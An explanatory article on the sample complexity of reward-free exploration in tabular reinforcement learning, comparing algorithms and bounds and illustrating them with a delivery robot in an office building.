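# The sample cost of reward-free exploration compared with learning for a single known reward

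## What is reward-free exploration, and what is it compared with?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Usually its objective is set from the start by a numerical reward that scores each action, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In reward-free exploration, the agent first gathers experience of its environment without any reward. It receives an objective only afterwards, when it can gather no more experience, and must then do nearly as well as possible at whatever objective it is given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the setting in its present form. The theory that grew out of it mainly concerns how much more experience an agent needs when it does not know its objective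 while exploring than when it does.

For example, a delivery robot might be new to an office building with 24 locations. It has four possible moves, and a run lasts 20 moves. The same move does not always end in the same place, because the floors are slippery and one door sticks. The robot has the building to itself for a while before the staff announce its errand, which may be to carry parcels to room 12, or to patrol the corridors and keep out of the kitchen.

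### States, policies and values

Theorists model this situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has S states (the 24 locations), A actions (the four moves) and a horizon of H steps (here 20). The transition probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s at step h leads to state s′. The reward rₕ(s, a) is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for taking action a in state s at step h. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on the route that led there. An episode, the usual unit of experience, is one run of H steps from a starting state. An MDP is tabular when it has finitely many states and actions and no assumed similarity among them, so a learner cannot use experience at the kitchen door to predict what happens at the lift.

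A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and every step. The step matters because the best action can depend on how much time is left. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) gives the example of tutoring software. For a student with a given level of knowledge, spaced practice may be best when the exam is far off and intensive practice when it is tomorrow. Similarly, a robot with three moves left should not head for a room ten moves away, because it cannot get there in time.

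The value of a policy is the total reward it collects, on average, from a given state to the end of the episode. The best achievable value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which runs backwards from the last step:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ [ rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and the value after the last step is zero. The recursion has two ingredients, the reward and the transition probabilities. An agent that knew the second exactly could work out the best policy for any reward by calculation alone, without another move. And the transition probabilities stay the same when the errand changes. Reward-free exploration rests on that separation.

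An agent can only estimate the probabilities from experience, so it aims for a policy that is nearly best. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best achievable. For the robot, whose total can be at most 20, ε = 0.5 means that the policy's expected total is at most half a point below the best. Since an unlucky run of data can mislead any method, guarantees also include a failure probability δ, and the final policy must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. The sample complexity is the number of episodes the agent needs to meet it.

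### Exploring first, planning afterwards

The protocol of Jin and colleagues has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes without seeing any reward. Before each episode it chooses a policy based on the data so far, and during the episode it records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function and computes a policy from its records, without interacting with the environment again. A method is better if it needs fewer episodes.

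An adversary may choose the reward after studying the robot's records, and may design an errand around the rooms it visited least. They may then choose further rewards after seeing how the robot handled earlier ones, and the same data must serve for all of them. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) covers these cases by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's plans for all reward functions are ε-optimal at once. This is stronger than a separate guarantee for each reward. If a robot had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each errand, it would fail about five errands in a hundred, and an adversary would look for those five.

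One motive for reward-free exploration is that engineers design rewards by trial and error. After seeing what behaviour a reward produces, they adjust it and train again, and collecting new data each time wastes a great deal of experience. Another motive is that a single environment often hosts many tasks. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) mentions recommender systems, whose operators keep retuning the balance between conflicting objectives, and robots that must be able to reach many different goals. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) adds scientific experiments and personalised medicine, where the right reward may still be unclear while the data are being collected.

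Data left over from an earlier task is a poor substitute for data from reward-free exploration, because an agent learning one task spends most of its episodes on what matters for that task. A robot that has mastered the way to room 12 may never have tried the basement stairs. Learning a good policy for a later reward requires data with good coverage, which means that each state and action appears often enough relative to how often any policy could visit it. When Jin and colleagues wrote, many algorithms could already compute good policies from a fixed dataset with good coverage, but there was little guidance on how to collect one. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward-free exploration as an upfront investment in coverage.

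### One reward, a limited list, or every reward

How much an agent must explore depends on what it must be ready for, and the literature distinguishes three demands.

The least demanding task is single-reward learning, in which the agent is given the reward or observes it while exploring. Theorists usually call this best-policy identification. The agent's performance during learning doesn't matter, because only the policy it returns at the end is evaluated.

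The heaviest is the reward-free demand: every possible reward, including an adversary's choice.

Reward-agnostic exploration lies between reward-free exploration and learning for a single known reward. The agent explores without seeing rewards, but will face only a limited list of them, chosen independently of the data. For example, the building's staff might list thirty possible errands before the robot arrives and keep the list hidden while it explores. If they instead wrote the list after reading the robot's records, they could choose errands that target gaps in its data, which would make even thirty errands demanding. Ridel and Cohen allow lists whose length is polynomial in S, A and H, and treat the single known reward as a list of length one, so the settings form a scale of increasing demand.

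Some papers change when or how the agent learns about the rewards. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the agent can see the whole list of reward functions before it explores and use it while exploring. In the paper by Zhang and colleagues, the agent never receives the reward function itself, only noisy samples of the reward on the transitions it recorded. This makes little difference for one task, because a reward function has SA unknown numbers while the transitions have roughly S²A. For N tasks there are SAN reward parameters, and no finite number of episodes is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. The reward-free results in the tradition of Jin and colleagues avoid this problem because the agent is given the reward function.

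The overhead of exploring without a known reward is the sample complexity of reward-free or reward-agnostic exploration divided by that of single-reward learning in the same setting. In the basic tabular case, serving every reward multiplies the sample complexity by a factor of S, while serving a limited list of rewards increases it much less. Either comparison is meaningful only if the single-reward sample complexity is correct.

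### What one known reward costs

The divisor is the number of episodes needed to learn an ε-optimal policy for one known reward, and it depends on whether the MDP's transition probabilities may change from step to step. If they are the same at every step, the MDP is time-homogeneous, and learning takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. If they may differ, the MDP is time-inhomogeneous, and learning takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. For example, a building where the door sticks equally often at all times is time-homogeneous, while one where a crowd fills the corridor at the tenth step of every run is time-inhomogeneous.

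A construction in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) shows where these expressions come from. In terms of the building, the robot starts in a lobby, where it can wait for any number of steps up to a limit. It then walks down a branching tree of corridors to one of many end rooms and takes an action there. That action sends it to a good room, which yields a reward of 1 at every step afterwards, or to a bad room, which yields nothing. The two rooms are equally likely, except that one combination of end room, action and step makes the good room slightly more likely, and the robot has to find that combination.

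There are on the order of SAH combinations of room, action and step, and each episode tests only one of them. About H points of reward are at stake, so a loss of ε corresponds to a coin bias of about ε/H, which takes on the order of (H/ε)² tosses to detect. Multiplying the number of combinations by the tosses for each gives on the order of SAH × H²/ε² = SAH³/ε² episodes. If the transitions cannot depend on the step, only SA combinations remain, and one factor of H drops out.

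Matching algorithms took longer to find. For time-inhomogeneous MDPs, Ménard and colleagues reached SAH³/ε² in 2020, but only for sufficiently small ε. Many algorithms of that period had the same limitation, called burn-in. UCBVI, a method from 2017, needs on the order of SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε episodes. The second term becomes negligible relative to the first as ε shrinks, but it is larger whenever ε exceeds 1/S. For the robot, 1/S is about 0.04 points out of 20, a much finer accuracy than anyone would ask for. At ε = 0.5, the second term is twelve times the first.

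In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the burn-in. Their algorithm needs SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, at every accuracy ε. This rate matches the lower bound, so only logarithmic factors and constants can be improved. Chen and Zhang used it as their benchmark in September 2026.

For the time-homogeneous case, Dann and Brunskill proved the lower bound of order SAH²/ε² in 2015, but their algorithm needed a further factor of S. Later algorithms removed that factor from the leading term. The most recent result, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, also removes a leftover logarithm of H, but its burn-in term grows with the eighth power of S. An earlier bound that they list keeps the logarithm and has a much smaller burn-in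 term, of order S². Neither bound achieves the optimal rate over the full range of accuracies.

### How to read and compare such bounds

An upper bound is a proven limit on how many episodes a particular algorithm needs. A lower bound means that for every algorithm, there is an environment in which it needs at least a certain number of episodes. When the two bounds match, the rate is known. Both describe the worst case over all MDPs with the given S, A and H, so a particular MDP may need far fewer episodes.

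Most of these papers also state their bounds with the symbol Õ, which omits constant factors and powers of logarithms that can be large. For the robot, with ε = 0.5, SAH³/ε² comes to about 3.1 million. The lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, one of the few with an explicit constant, is H³SA/(3456 ε²) × log(1/δ), which at δ = 0.05 is roughly 2,700 episodes. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, contains the fifth power of a logarithm that is about 25 in this example, so the omitted factor is near ten million. Such figures can't be used to budget the robot's time, but the bounds do show how the number of episodes grows: it quadruples when the tolerated error is halved and doubles when the number of locations doubles. The ratio of the reward-free rate to the single-reward rate likewise describes growth, not an actual number of episodes.

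Papers use different conventions, and these can be mistaken for differences in results. Most authors let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so an episode can total H. Zhou and colleagues instead cap the episode's total at 1, and their leading term is SA/ε², with no H. Dividing the per-step rewards by H converts the first scale to the second. An error of ε then becomes ε/H, and SA/(ε/H)² is SAH²/ε², the familiar rate. Some papers also count single transitions rather than episodes, which multiplies the count by H. Unless labeled otherwise, rates here use the most common convention, with per-step rewards between 0 and 1 and experience counted in episodes.

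Time-homogeneity causes the most trouble because papers often compare time-homogeneous results with time-inhomogeneous ones. The 2020 algorithm of Jin and colleagues handles time-inhomogeneous MDPs and needs S²AH⁵/ε² episodes to leading order, while the single-reward rate they quote beside it, SAH²/ε², is for the time-homogeneous case. Dividing one by the other suggests that reward-free exploration needs S × H³ times as many episodes. One factor of H comes from the mismatch, and the other two came from inefficiencies in the algorithm that later work removed. The factor of S is correct because it is supported by a lower bound that holds even when the transitions are the same at every step.

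Ménard and colleagues warned that their comparison table sets upper bounds for the time-inhomogeneous case against lower bounds for the time-homogeneous one. Their algorithms appeared to be a factor of H worse than optimal, but they suspected that the lower bounds were too low. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved this within months for a single known reward, and Ridel and Cohen proved it for reward-free exploration only in 2026.

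## How can an agent explore so that any later reward can be served?

If an agent could place itself in any state, it could try every action equally often in each one and estimate the transition probabilities from the results before learning its reward. But the delivery robot starts every run in the lobby, so to learn what happens on the basement stairs, it must first get there over slippery floors within 20 moves. It also cannot skip a place that looks unpromising because, as Steier points out, some reward function gives reward only there.

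Exploring without rewards is therefore largely a problem of reaching the environment's states. Jin and colleagues reduced it to a long series of problems that theorists already knew how to solve.

### Learning a route to every state

Jin and colleagues' algorithm picks one state and one step, such as the basement stairs at step 7, and sets an artificial reward of 1 for being there at that step and 0 for everything else. Under this reward, a policy's value is the probability that it brings the robot to the stairs at step 7, so the best policy is the one most likely to do so. Finding that policy is an ordinary single-reward learning problem, for which they used EULER, an algorithm Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019.

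EULER runs for N₀ episodes and follows a new policy in each as it learns. The agent keeps all N₀ policies but changes each one so that the robot chooses among its four moves at random when it reaches the stairs at step 7. The artificial reward gave the robot no reason to prefer any move after arriving, and the agent needs data on all four.

The agent repeats this for every state and every step, which for the robot means 24 × 20 = 480 runs of EULER, and pools the resulting policies. In each of N further episodes, it draws a policy at random from the pool, follows it and records what happens. The estimate of Pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the share of recorded visits to state s with action a at step h that led to s′. When the agent later receives a reward, it can use any planner to compute a policy from that reward and the estimated probabilities. For example, the Bellman recursion gives the exact best policy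 for the estimated model, while natural policy gradient, a method popular in practice, starts from random behaviour and shifts probability towards better actions round by round.

The choice of EULER matters for places that are hard to reach. Suppose the best route to a room succeeds with probability λ, and the agent needs a policy that succeeds at least half as often. Its shortfall can then be at most λ/2. Under a standard guarantee, the shortfall after N₀ episodes is about √(1/N₀), so the agent needs on the order of 1/λ² episodes. EULER's shortfall also shrinks with the value of the best policy, which here is λ. It is about √(λ/N₀), apart from factors of S, A and H and a smaller term, so on the order of 1/λ episodes are enough. If the best route reaches the room once in a thousand runs, EULER needs on the order of a thousand episodes instead of a million.

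### Which states the agent can ignore

Some places stay out of reach however long the agent practises. Jin and colleagues call a state s significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with at least a certain probability θ:

max over π of Pₕ^π(s) ≥ θ,

where Pₕ^π(s) is the probability that policy π is in state s at step h. In their toy example, the agent moves from a starting state to one of four others. No action ever leads to one of the four, and the best action reaches another with a probability of one in a million. With θ at one in a hundred thousand, both of these are insignificant and the agent can forget them.

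For the significant states, the algorithm comes with a coverage guarantee. Let μₕ(s, a) be the probability that a data-collection episode takes action a in state s at step h. If N₀ is on the order of S²AH⁴/θ, then with high probability every significant state satisfies, for every action a and every policy π,

Pₕ^π(s, a) / μₕ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH.

Each factor in 2SAH comes from a part of the algorithm. The 2 is there because EULER's policies for a given state and step reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best route does. The A comes from choosing randomly among the A actions, which spreads the visits over them. The SH comes from the pool, where only one of the SH groups of policies was trained for this state and step. For the robot, 2SAH is 3,840. If the best route gets it to the stairs at step 7 in half of all runs, the data contain each move from there at least once per 7,680 episodes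 on average. That is sparse, but the guarantee is relative to what any policy could achieve, so a place that is ten times harder to reach may get a tenth of the data, and it also matters a tenth as much.

The same reasoning shows why the insignificant states add little error, even if the agent's estimates there are completely wrong. There are at most S of them at any step, and any policy reaches each with probability below θ, so the probability of being in one of them is at most Sθ. A wrong estimate there changes the predicted remaining reward by at most H, so the total error over H steps is at most H²Sθ. Jin and colleagues set θ = ε/(2SH²), which keeps this error to at most ε/2.

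For the robot, with ε = 0.5, the threshold is about one in 38,000. If an adversary put the whole reward in a cupboard that no policy enters more often than that, even a robot with perfect knowledge of the building would almost never collect it. A robot that doesn't know about the cupboard therefore loses very little expected reward.

### Why one model serves every reward

Jin and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a policy π's expected total reward in the estimated model, V̂(π), is within ε of its true expected total reward, V(π). With high probability, this bound holds for all policies and all rewards at once.

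That is all a planner needs. Let π* be the policy that is truly best for the reward, and π̂ the one that the planner returns. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is the model's error about the best policy, which is at most ε. The second compares the two policies inside the model, where π̂ is within ε of optimal, so π* can beat it by at most ε. The third is the model's error about π̂, which is also at most ε. The total loss is therefore at most 3ε, and aiming for an error of ε/3 from the start reduces it to ε while changing only constants. If the model's error is at most 0.2 points for every policy and the planner is accurate to within 0.1, the robot loses at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 points.

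The guarantee has to cover all policies because π̂ depends on the data. A planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, so if the model overestimated the value of even one policy, the planner might well choose it. The guarantee does not require every transition probability to be accurate, which would be impossible because the agent may never have seen some states.

The number of episodes follows from two quantities. One is the error of the model's one-step predictions, meaning its estimates of the average value of the next state. Averaged over the data, the squared error is on the order of H²S/N. The H² is there because values can be as large as H, and the S because the bound must hold for every possible value function at once, and a value function consists of S numbers that may each be anything. The other quantity is coverage: no policy meets a significant state and action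 more than 2SAH times as often as the data do. Under any policy, the average squared error at one step is therefore at most on the order of 2SAH × H²S/N. Taking the square root and adding up over H steps gives

H × √(2SAH × H²S/N) = √(2S²AH⁵/N).

This falls to ε when N is on the order of S²AH⁵/ε². Learning the routes takes additional episodes, which brings the full bound to S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε, up to logarithms. The burn-in term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, comes from SH runs of EULER with S²AH⁴/θ episodes each. For the robot at ε = 0.5, it is about 115,000 times the other term. If the bound reflected the number of episodes actually needed, the robot would spend nearly all its time learning routes. None of that experience would improve its model, because the algorithm builds the model only from the N episodes that follow.

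### How the upper bound fell

Two older algorithms already explored in a way that could serve any reward. One is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. It counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there a fixed number of times, and it treats unknown states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards them. Jin and colleagues analysed a version in which known states give no reward, so the agent is rewarded only for reaching unknown ones. Their bound is S²AH¹¹/ε³ episodes and is also inversely proportional to the permitted failure probability, whereas later bounds grow only with the logarithm of its inverse.

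The bound for R-MAX grows as 1/ε³ because the algorithm requires the same number of visits to every state and action, however hard the state is to reach. It needs on the order of SH⁸/ε² visits to each action in a state before the state counts as known, and it must continue until the chance of reaching an unknown state is about ε/H³. Dividing the total number of visits required across all SA state-action pairs by that chance gives the bound. Jin and colleagues removed a factor of 1/ε, and most of the powers of H, by requiring visits in proportion to how reachable each state is.

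Fiechter designed an even older algorithm, in 1994, for a single reward in a setting where later rewards are discounted by a factor γ. His agent computes how wrong its value estimates could be and goes where the possible error is largest. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) noticed that these error bounds don't depend on the reward, so nearly the same algorithm works for every reward. Fiechter's original rate is S²AH⁷/ε³, where H stands for 1/(1 − γ). His proof lacked some union bounds, which extend a guarantee for one estimate to all estimates at once. Kaufmann and colleagues supplied them.

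Their version, RF-UCRL, computes a number Eₕ(s, a) for each state, action and step. With high probability, it is an upper bound on the model's error about any policy under any reward from that point on. Slightly simplified, it obeys

Eₕ(s, a) = min{ H, H√(2β/n) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Eₕ₊₁(s′, a′) },

where n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, P̂ₕ is the estimated transition probability, and β is a slowly growing term of order S + log(1/δ). This is the Bellman recursion with uncertainty in the place of reward. The agent always takes the action with the largest E, so it heads for places where its model is poor, even if they lie many steps away. It stops when E at the starting state is at most ε/2.

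RF-UCRL needs on the order of S²AH⁴/ε² episodes, a factor of H fewer than the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. The saving arises because the analysis of RF-UCRL counts each episode at all H steps, while the older coverage guarantee counts an episode only towards the one state and step that its policy was trained to reach. RF-UCRL also needs no separate runs of EULER, and the agent uses the data it has collected to decide when to stop exploring.

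Kaufmann and colleagues also tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states, in which the agent starts in the middle, moves left or right, and goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent acting at random never reached the ends of the chain within 20 steps. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and its estimate of the best value was almost as good as that of an agent allowed to sample any transition at will. A companion algorithm with access to the reward, which was at the right-hand end, concentrated on that side and stopped much sooner, even though the two algorithms have the same proven worst-case rate. The experiment left out the algorithm of Jin and colleagues because their theorem gives its settings only up to unspecified constants.

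Ménard and colleagues removed another factor of H in the same year with an algorithm called RF-Express. RF-UCRL's error bound allows the value of the next state to vary between 0 and H at every step, and so counts H² of variance per step. But an episode's total reward is at most H, so its variance is at most H², and a version of the Bellman equation for variances shows that the steps' contributions add up to this variance. RF-UCRL's bound therefore overstates the sum by a factor of H.

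Researchers had already used this fact for single rewards, where the agent can estimate the variances from its data. Without a reward there is no value function and hence no variance to estimate. Ménard and colleagues got round this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If Var is the variance of the next state's value at a given step and n the number of earlier visits, the model's error over an episode is roughly a sum of terms √(Var/n), and

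Σ √(Var/n) ≤ √(Σ Var) × √(Σ 1/n).

The agent can reduce the factor √(Σ 1/n) during exploration because it does not depend on the reward. It does not need to reduce √(Σ Var), which is at most H for every possible reward.

This is why RF-Express uses an unusual exploration bonus, the term that draws an agent toward things it has seldom tried. Bonuses normally shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. In RF-Express the bonus shrinks as 1/n, like the squared error, and the algorithm takes a square root only at the starting state, when it checks whether to stop. After a hundred visits, a 1/√n bonus is down to a tenth of its initial size and a 1/n bonus to a hundredth. The agent therefore moves on from familiar places sooner and explores more widely.

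RF-Express needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes for every ε up to 1, with no separate burn-in term, but the constant in its guarantee is above two million. This rate matches the lower bound that Ridel and Cohen proved in 2026, and Chen and Zhang still cited the rate as optimal that September.

### When the whole episode pays at most 1

RF-Express is for time-inhomogeneous MDPs, and time-homogeneous ones should again take a factor of H fewer episodes. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) achieved this in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, under a weaker assumption about the reward. They cap the total reward of an episode at 1 but allow all of it to arrive in a single step, as in a win at Go. Their algorithm needs S²A/ε² episodes, with only a logarithmic dependence on H. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, this becomes S²AH²/ε².

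The obstacle was states that an agent rarely enters but then stays in for many steps. Suppose that at every step the robot has a one in ten thousand chance of ending up in a storeroom whose door locks behind it until the end of the run. It gets trapped in about 0.2 per cent of its 20-step runs, but then usually stays for many steps, so it spends an average of about 0.02 steps per run in the storeroom, ten times the probability of entering. This ratio grows with the horizon. Earlier methods needed data in proportion to the average number of visits, and an agent may go through many episodes without entering the storeroom once. But when the total reward in an episode is at most 1, ignoring the storeroom lowers the expected total by no more than the probability of entering it.

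Zhang, Du and Ji therefore cap the number of visits that count within an episode. Exploration runs in stages, and the agent earns an artificial reward for each visit to a state-action pair that is still below its quota. The quota halves from one stage to the next, so pairs that are hard to reach end up with smaller quotas. Planning must also respect the caps. Tracking every visit count would greatly increase the number of states, so the planner adds a dead-end state to the model instead. If the cap for a group of states is Z visits, each visit to the group sends the agent to the dead end with probability 1/Z, which ends the episode after about Z visits on average.

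The table lists the upper bounds for tabular MDPs, without constants, logarithms or the dependence on the failure probability.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Episodes | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter (1994) | same at every step, discounted rewards | S²AH⁷/ε³, with H standing for 1/(1 − γ) | go where the possible error is largest |
| R-MAX (2002), in the reward-free version of Jin and colleagues | may differ by step | S²AH¹¹/ε³ | reward the agent for reaching unknown states |
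| Jin and colleagues (2020) | may differ by step | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | collect data in proportion to reachability |
| RF-UCRL, Kaufmann and colleagues (2020) | may differ by step | S²AH⁴/ε² | one adaptive run, in which each episode counts at every step |
| RF-Express, Ménard and colleagues (2020) | may differ by step | S²AH³/ε² | bound the variance of the whole episode, bonus of 1/n |
| Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) | same at every step | S²AH²/ε² | cap the visits that count in an episode |
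| Ridel and Cohen (2026) | may differ by step | S²AH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | one run with a reward that shrinks with each visit |

### A single policy that covers everything

RF-Express changes its policy after every episode. An agent can instead look for one exploration policy that covers the environment well and follow it for as long as necessary. An obvious candidate is the policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible, an approach called maximum-entropy exploration. Hazan, Kakade, Singh and Van Soest gave an algorithm for finding such policies in 2018.

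Jin and colleagues worked out how many episodes would be enough for this approach in the reward-free setting. Their objective was the average logarithm of the visit probabilities. A policy that maximised it exactly would have good coverage, but the 2018 algorithm only gets close to the maximum, and the number of episodes it needs grows with the cube of the precision. A shortfall on the order of 1/S is small enough for good coverage, and it can be reached with a number of episodes proportional to S⁵. Ridel and Cohen cite this as what the method requires, but Jin and colleagues showed only that S⁵ is sufficient, and wrote that a sharper analysis might lower it.

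Maximizing the entropy of the visit distribution is a different and easier objective. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find a policy within ε of the maximum entropy in about SAH²/ε² episodes for small ε, with no factor of S² in the leading term. But high entropy only weakly guarantees coverage. A state with visit probability p contributes −p log p to the entropy, which is close to zero when p is tiny, so a policy can almost completely neglect a rare state and still have high entropy. By contrast, log p on its own falls without limit as p approaches zero.

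Ridel and Cohen went back to the logarithm and found a cheaper way to optimise it. Let μₕ(s, a) now be the probability that an exploration policy takes action a in state s at step h. The ideal policy minimises

f(μ) = −Σ log μₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all SAH combinations of state, action and step. A short calculation shows that this policy covers the whole environment. Suppose that μ* is the minimum, and let μ^π be the visit probabilities of any other policy π. An agent can mix the two by following π in a small fraction α of its episodes. The mixture changes each μ* by α(μ^π − μ*), which changes f by about

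−α Σ (μ^π/μ* − 1).

Since μ* is already the minimum, this change cannot be negative. The ratios μ^π/μ* therefore add up to at most SAH, the number of terms. The robot has 1,920 of these ratios, and for any policy they average at most 1, so on average the policy makes its visits no more often than the exploration policy does. In the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, each ratio could be as high as 3,840.

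The agent cannot solve this minimisation directly, because it does not know which visit probabilities are achievable until it knows the transitions. Ridel and Cohen approximate the solution with a single run of an online-learning algorithm, a method built for rewards that change from one episode to the next. Before each episode, the artificial reward for every combination of state, action and step is

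1 / (c + number of visits so far),

where c is a constant on the order of SH² that keeps the early rewards from being too large. The exploration policy is the average of all the policies that the agent followed during the run.

The coverage of this policy follows from adding up the artificial rewards. Successive visits to the same combination earn rewards of about 1/c, 1/(c + 1), 1/(c + 2) and so on, so their sum grows only logarithmically. Over the whole run, the agent collects at most about SAH log T, where T is the number of episodes. If another policy would have visited certain combinations far more often than the agent did, it would have collected much more, because the rewards stay high where the agent rarely goes. Online-learning algorithms rule out such a policy because they limit regret, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have collected in hindsight. The sum of the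 ratios is therefore at most SAH times logarithmic factors, which is nearly the ideal value. This bound covers every combination that the exploration policy visits with more than a tiny probability, and no policy can spend much time in the rest.

This run takes on the order of S²AH⁴/ε episodes, compared with S⁴AH⁷/ε for the many runs of EULER, a reduction by a factor of 4.6 million for the robot. The agent then follows the exploration policy for about S²AH³/ε² episodes to collect its data. Once the reward is known, the planner subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of actions with little data, so that it does not choose an action because a few lucky visits made its estimate too high.

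As Ridel and Cohen acknowledge, the method does not improve on RF-Express for an agent that must be ready for every reward. Their extra term is larger than the main one whenever ε exceeds 1/H, and for the robot at ε = 0.5 it is ten times as large. Using fewer episodes to find an exploration policy helps when the agent faces only a limited list of rewards, because the agent then needs fewer episodes of data and the search makes up a larger share of the total.

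## Why does serving every reward cost a factor of S more?

The best algorithms for reward-free exploration need S times as many episodes as learning for a single known reward, and theorems from 2020 and 2026 rule out anything better in the worst case. The extra episodes are needed to learn more about what each action leads to, not to reach more places. An agent that must be ready for every reward needs this additional knowledge even when it faces only one decision.

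### A lift that stops at random

Suppose the delivery robot finds a lift with a faulty control panel. Whichever button the robot presses, the lift takes it to one of k = 100 floors, chosen uniformly at random. The robot doesn't know the probabilities and can only estimate them by riding the lift.

If the robot knows its errand in advance, this is easy. Say it earns 1 point for arriving on an even-numbered floor and nothing otherwise. To predict what a ride is worth, it needs a single number, the share of rides that end on an even floor. The reward from one ride has a standard deviation of ½, so the average over m rides has a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). The mean size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

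mean error ≈ √(2/π) × 1/(2√m) = √(1/(2πm)).

This falls to 0.05 after about 64 rides.

Now suppose that the staff look at the robot's records after the last ride and only then announce the errand. After 64 rides, the robot has still not seen about 53 floors. If the staff offer 1 point for arriving on any of those floors, the robot estimates that a ride is worth nothing, but its true value is about 0.53 points. If the robot could earn a certain 0.3 points by staying where it is, it would stay and earn about 0.23 points less on average than by riding.

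More rides help only slowly, because the errors no longer cancel. With the even-floor errand, the robot overestimates some even floors and underestimates others, and most of this averages out. An errand chosen afterwards can pay only on the floors that the robot has underestimated. The largest error that any reward between 0 and 1 can cause is the total variation distance between the true probabilities p and the estimates p̂:

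TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(i) − p̂(i)|.

The ½ is there because the underestimates make up exactly half of the sum. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) uses this distance for the same reason: it controls the averages of all functions with values between 0 and 1 at once. The estimate for one floor has a standard deviation of about √(1/(km)). Multiplying by √(2/π), adding up k such errors and halving the result gives

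mean TV ≈ (k/2) × √(2/(πkm)) = √(k/(2πm)).

That is √k times the error for the fixed errand, so the robot needs about k times as many rides to match it. For a mean error of 0.05, it needs about 6,300 rides instead of 64. By then it has visited each floor about 63 times. Its estimate for a typical floor is off by a tenth of a percentage point, but an adversary can add these small errors together.

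Counting the possible rewards also leads to a factor of k. Consider rewards that pay 1 point on some set of floors and nothing elsewhere. For a set chosen before the rides, the probability that the robot underestimates its value by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). There are 2ᵏ possible sets, so the probability that it underestimates at least one of them by that much is at most 2ᵏ × e^(−2mε²). Keeping this below δ takes

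m = (k log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

rides. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that comes to about 14,500 rides, while a single set needs about 600. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (2026) includes a proof along these lines that (k + log(1/δ))/ε² samples are enough to learn any distribution over k outcomes to within ε in total variation. The number of rewards enters only through its logarithm, which is why exponentially many rewards multiply the cost by about k and not by something astronomical.

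The same difference appears at every state and action of a larger MDP. The Bellman recursion uses the transition probabilities only to compute the average value of the next state, Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′). For a known reward, the best achievable values form one fixed list of S numbers, so the agent needs one average per state and action. If the reward can be anything, the list can be too, so the agent needs the whole distribution over S possible next states.

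In Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, for example, the agent finds its exploration policy in the same way whether it must serve a limited list of rewards or every reward. To serve every reward, it follows that policy for S times as many episodes, so it makes S times as many visits to each place.

### Why a cleverer method does not help

The calculation so far covers only one way of estimating the probabilities, and another might need fewer rides. An agent also only has to choose well, so an error in its predicted values does no harm if it affects all its options equally. Jin and colleagues could not show directly that choosing well requires learning the full distribution, so they built a large family of MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities and proved that a successful agent's policies reveal which one it has explored.

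In the simplest version, an agent in a single starting state chooses among A actions, each of which leads to one of 2n final states. In terms of the building, the robot stands in a hall with A faulty lifts that all serve the same 2n floors. Each lift stops at floor s with probability

q(s) = (1 + αv(s)) / 2n,

where α is a small number and v(s) is +1 for half of the floors and −1 for the other half. With 100 floors and α = 0.1, half of the floors have a probability of 1.1 per cent and the other half 0.9 per cent. The arrangement of +1s and −1s is the lift's pattern, and it is the only thing the robot does not know.

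The patterns come from a packing, a collection in which any two members are clearly different. Here, any two patterns agree on between 45 and 55 per cent of the floors. Two patterns drawn at random rarely fall outside that range when n is large, so the number of candidate patterns for each lift, M, grows exponentially with n.

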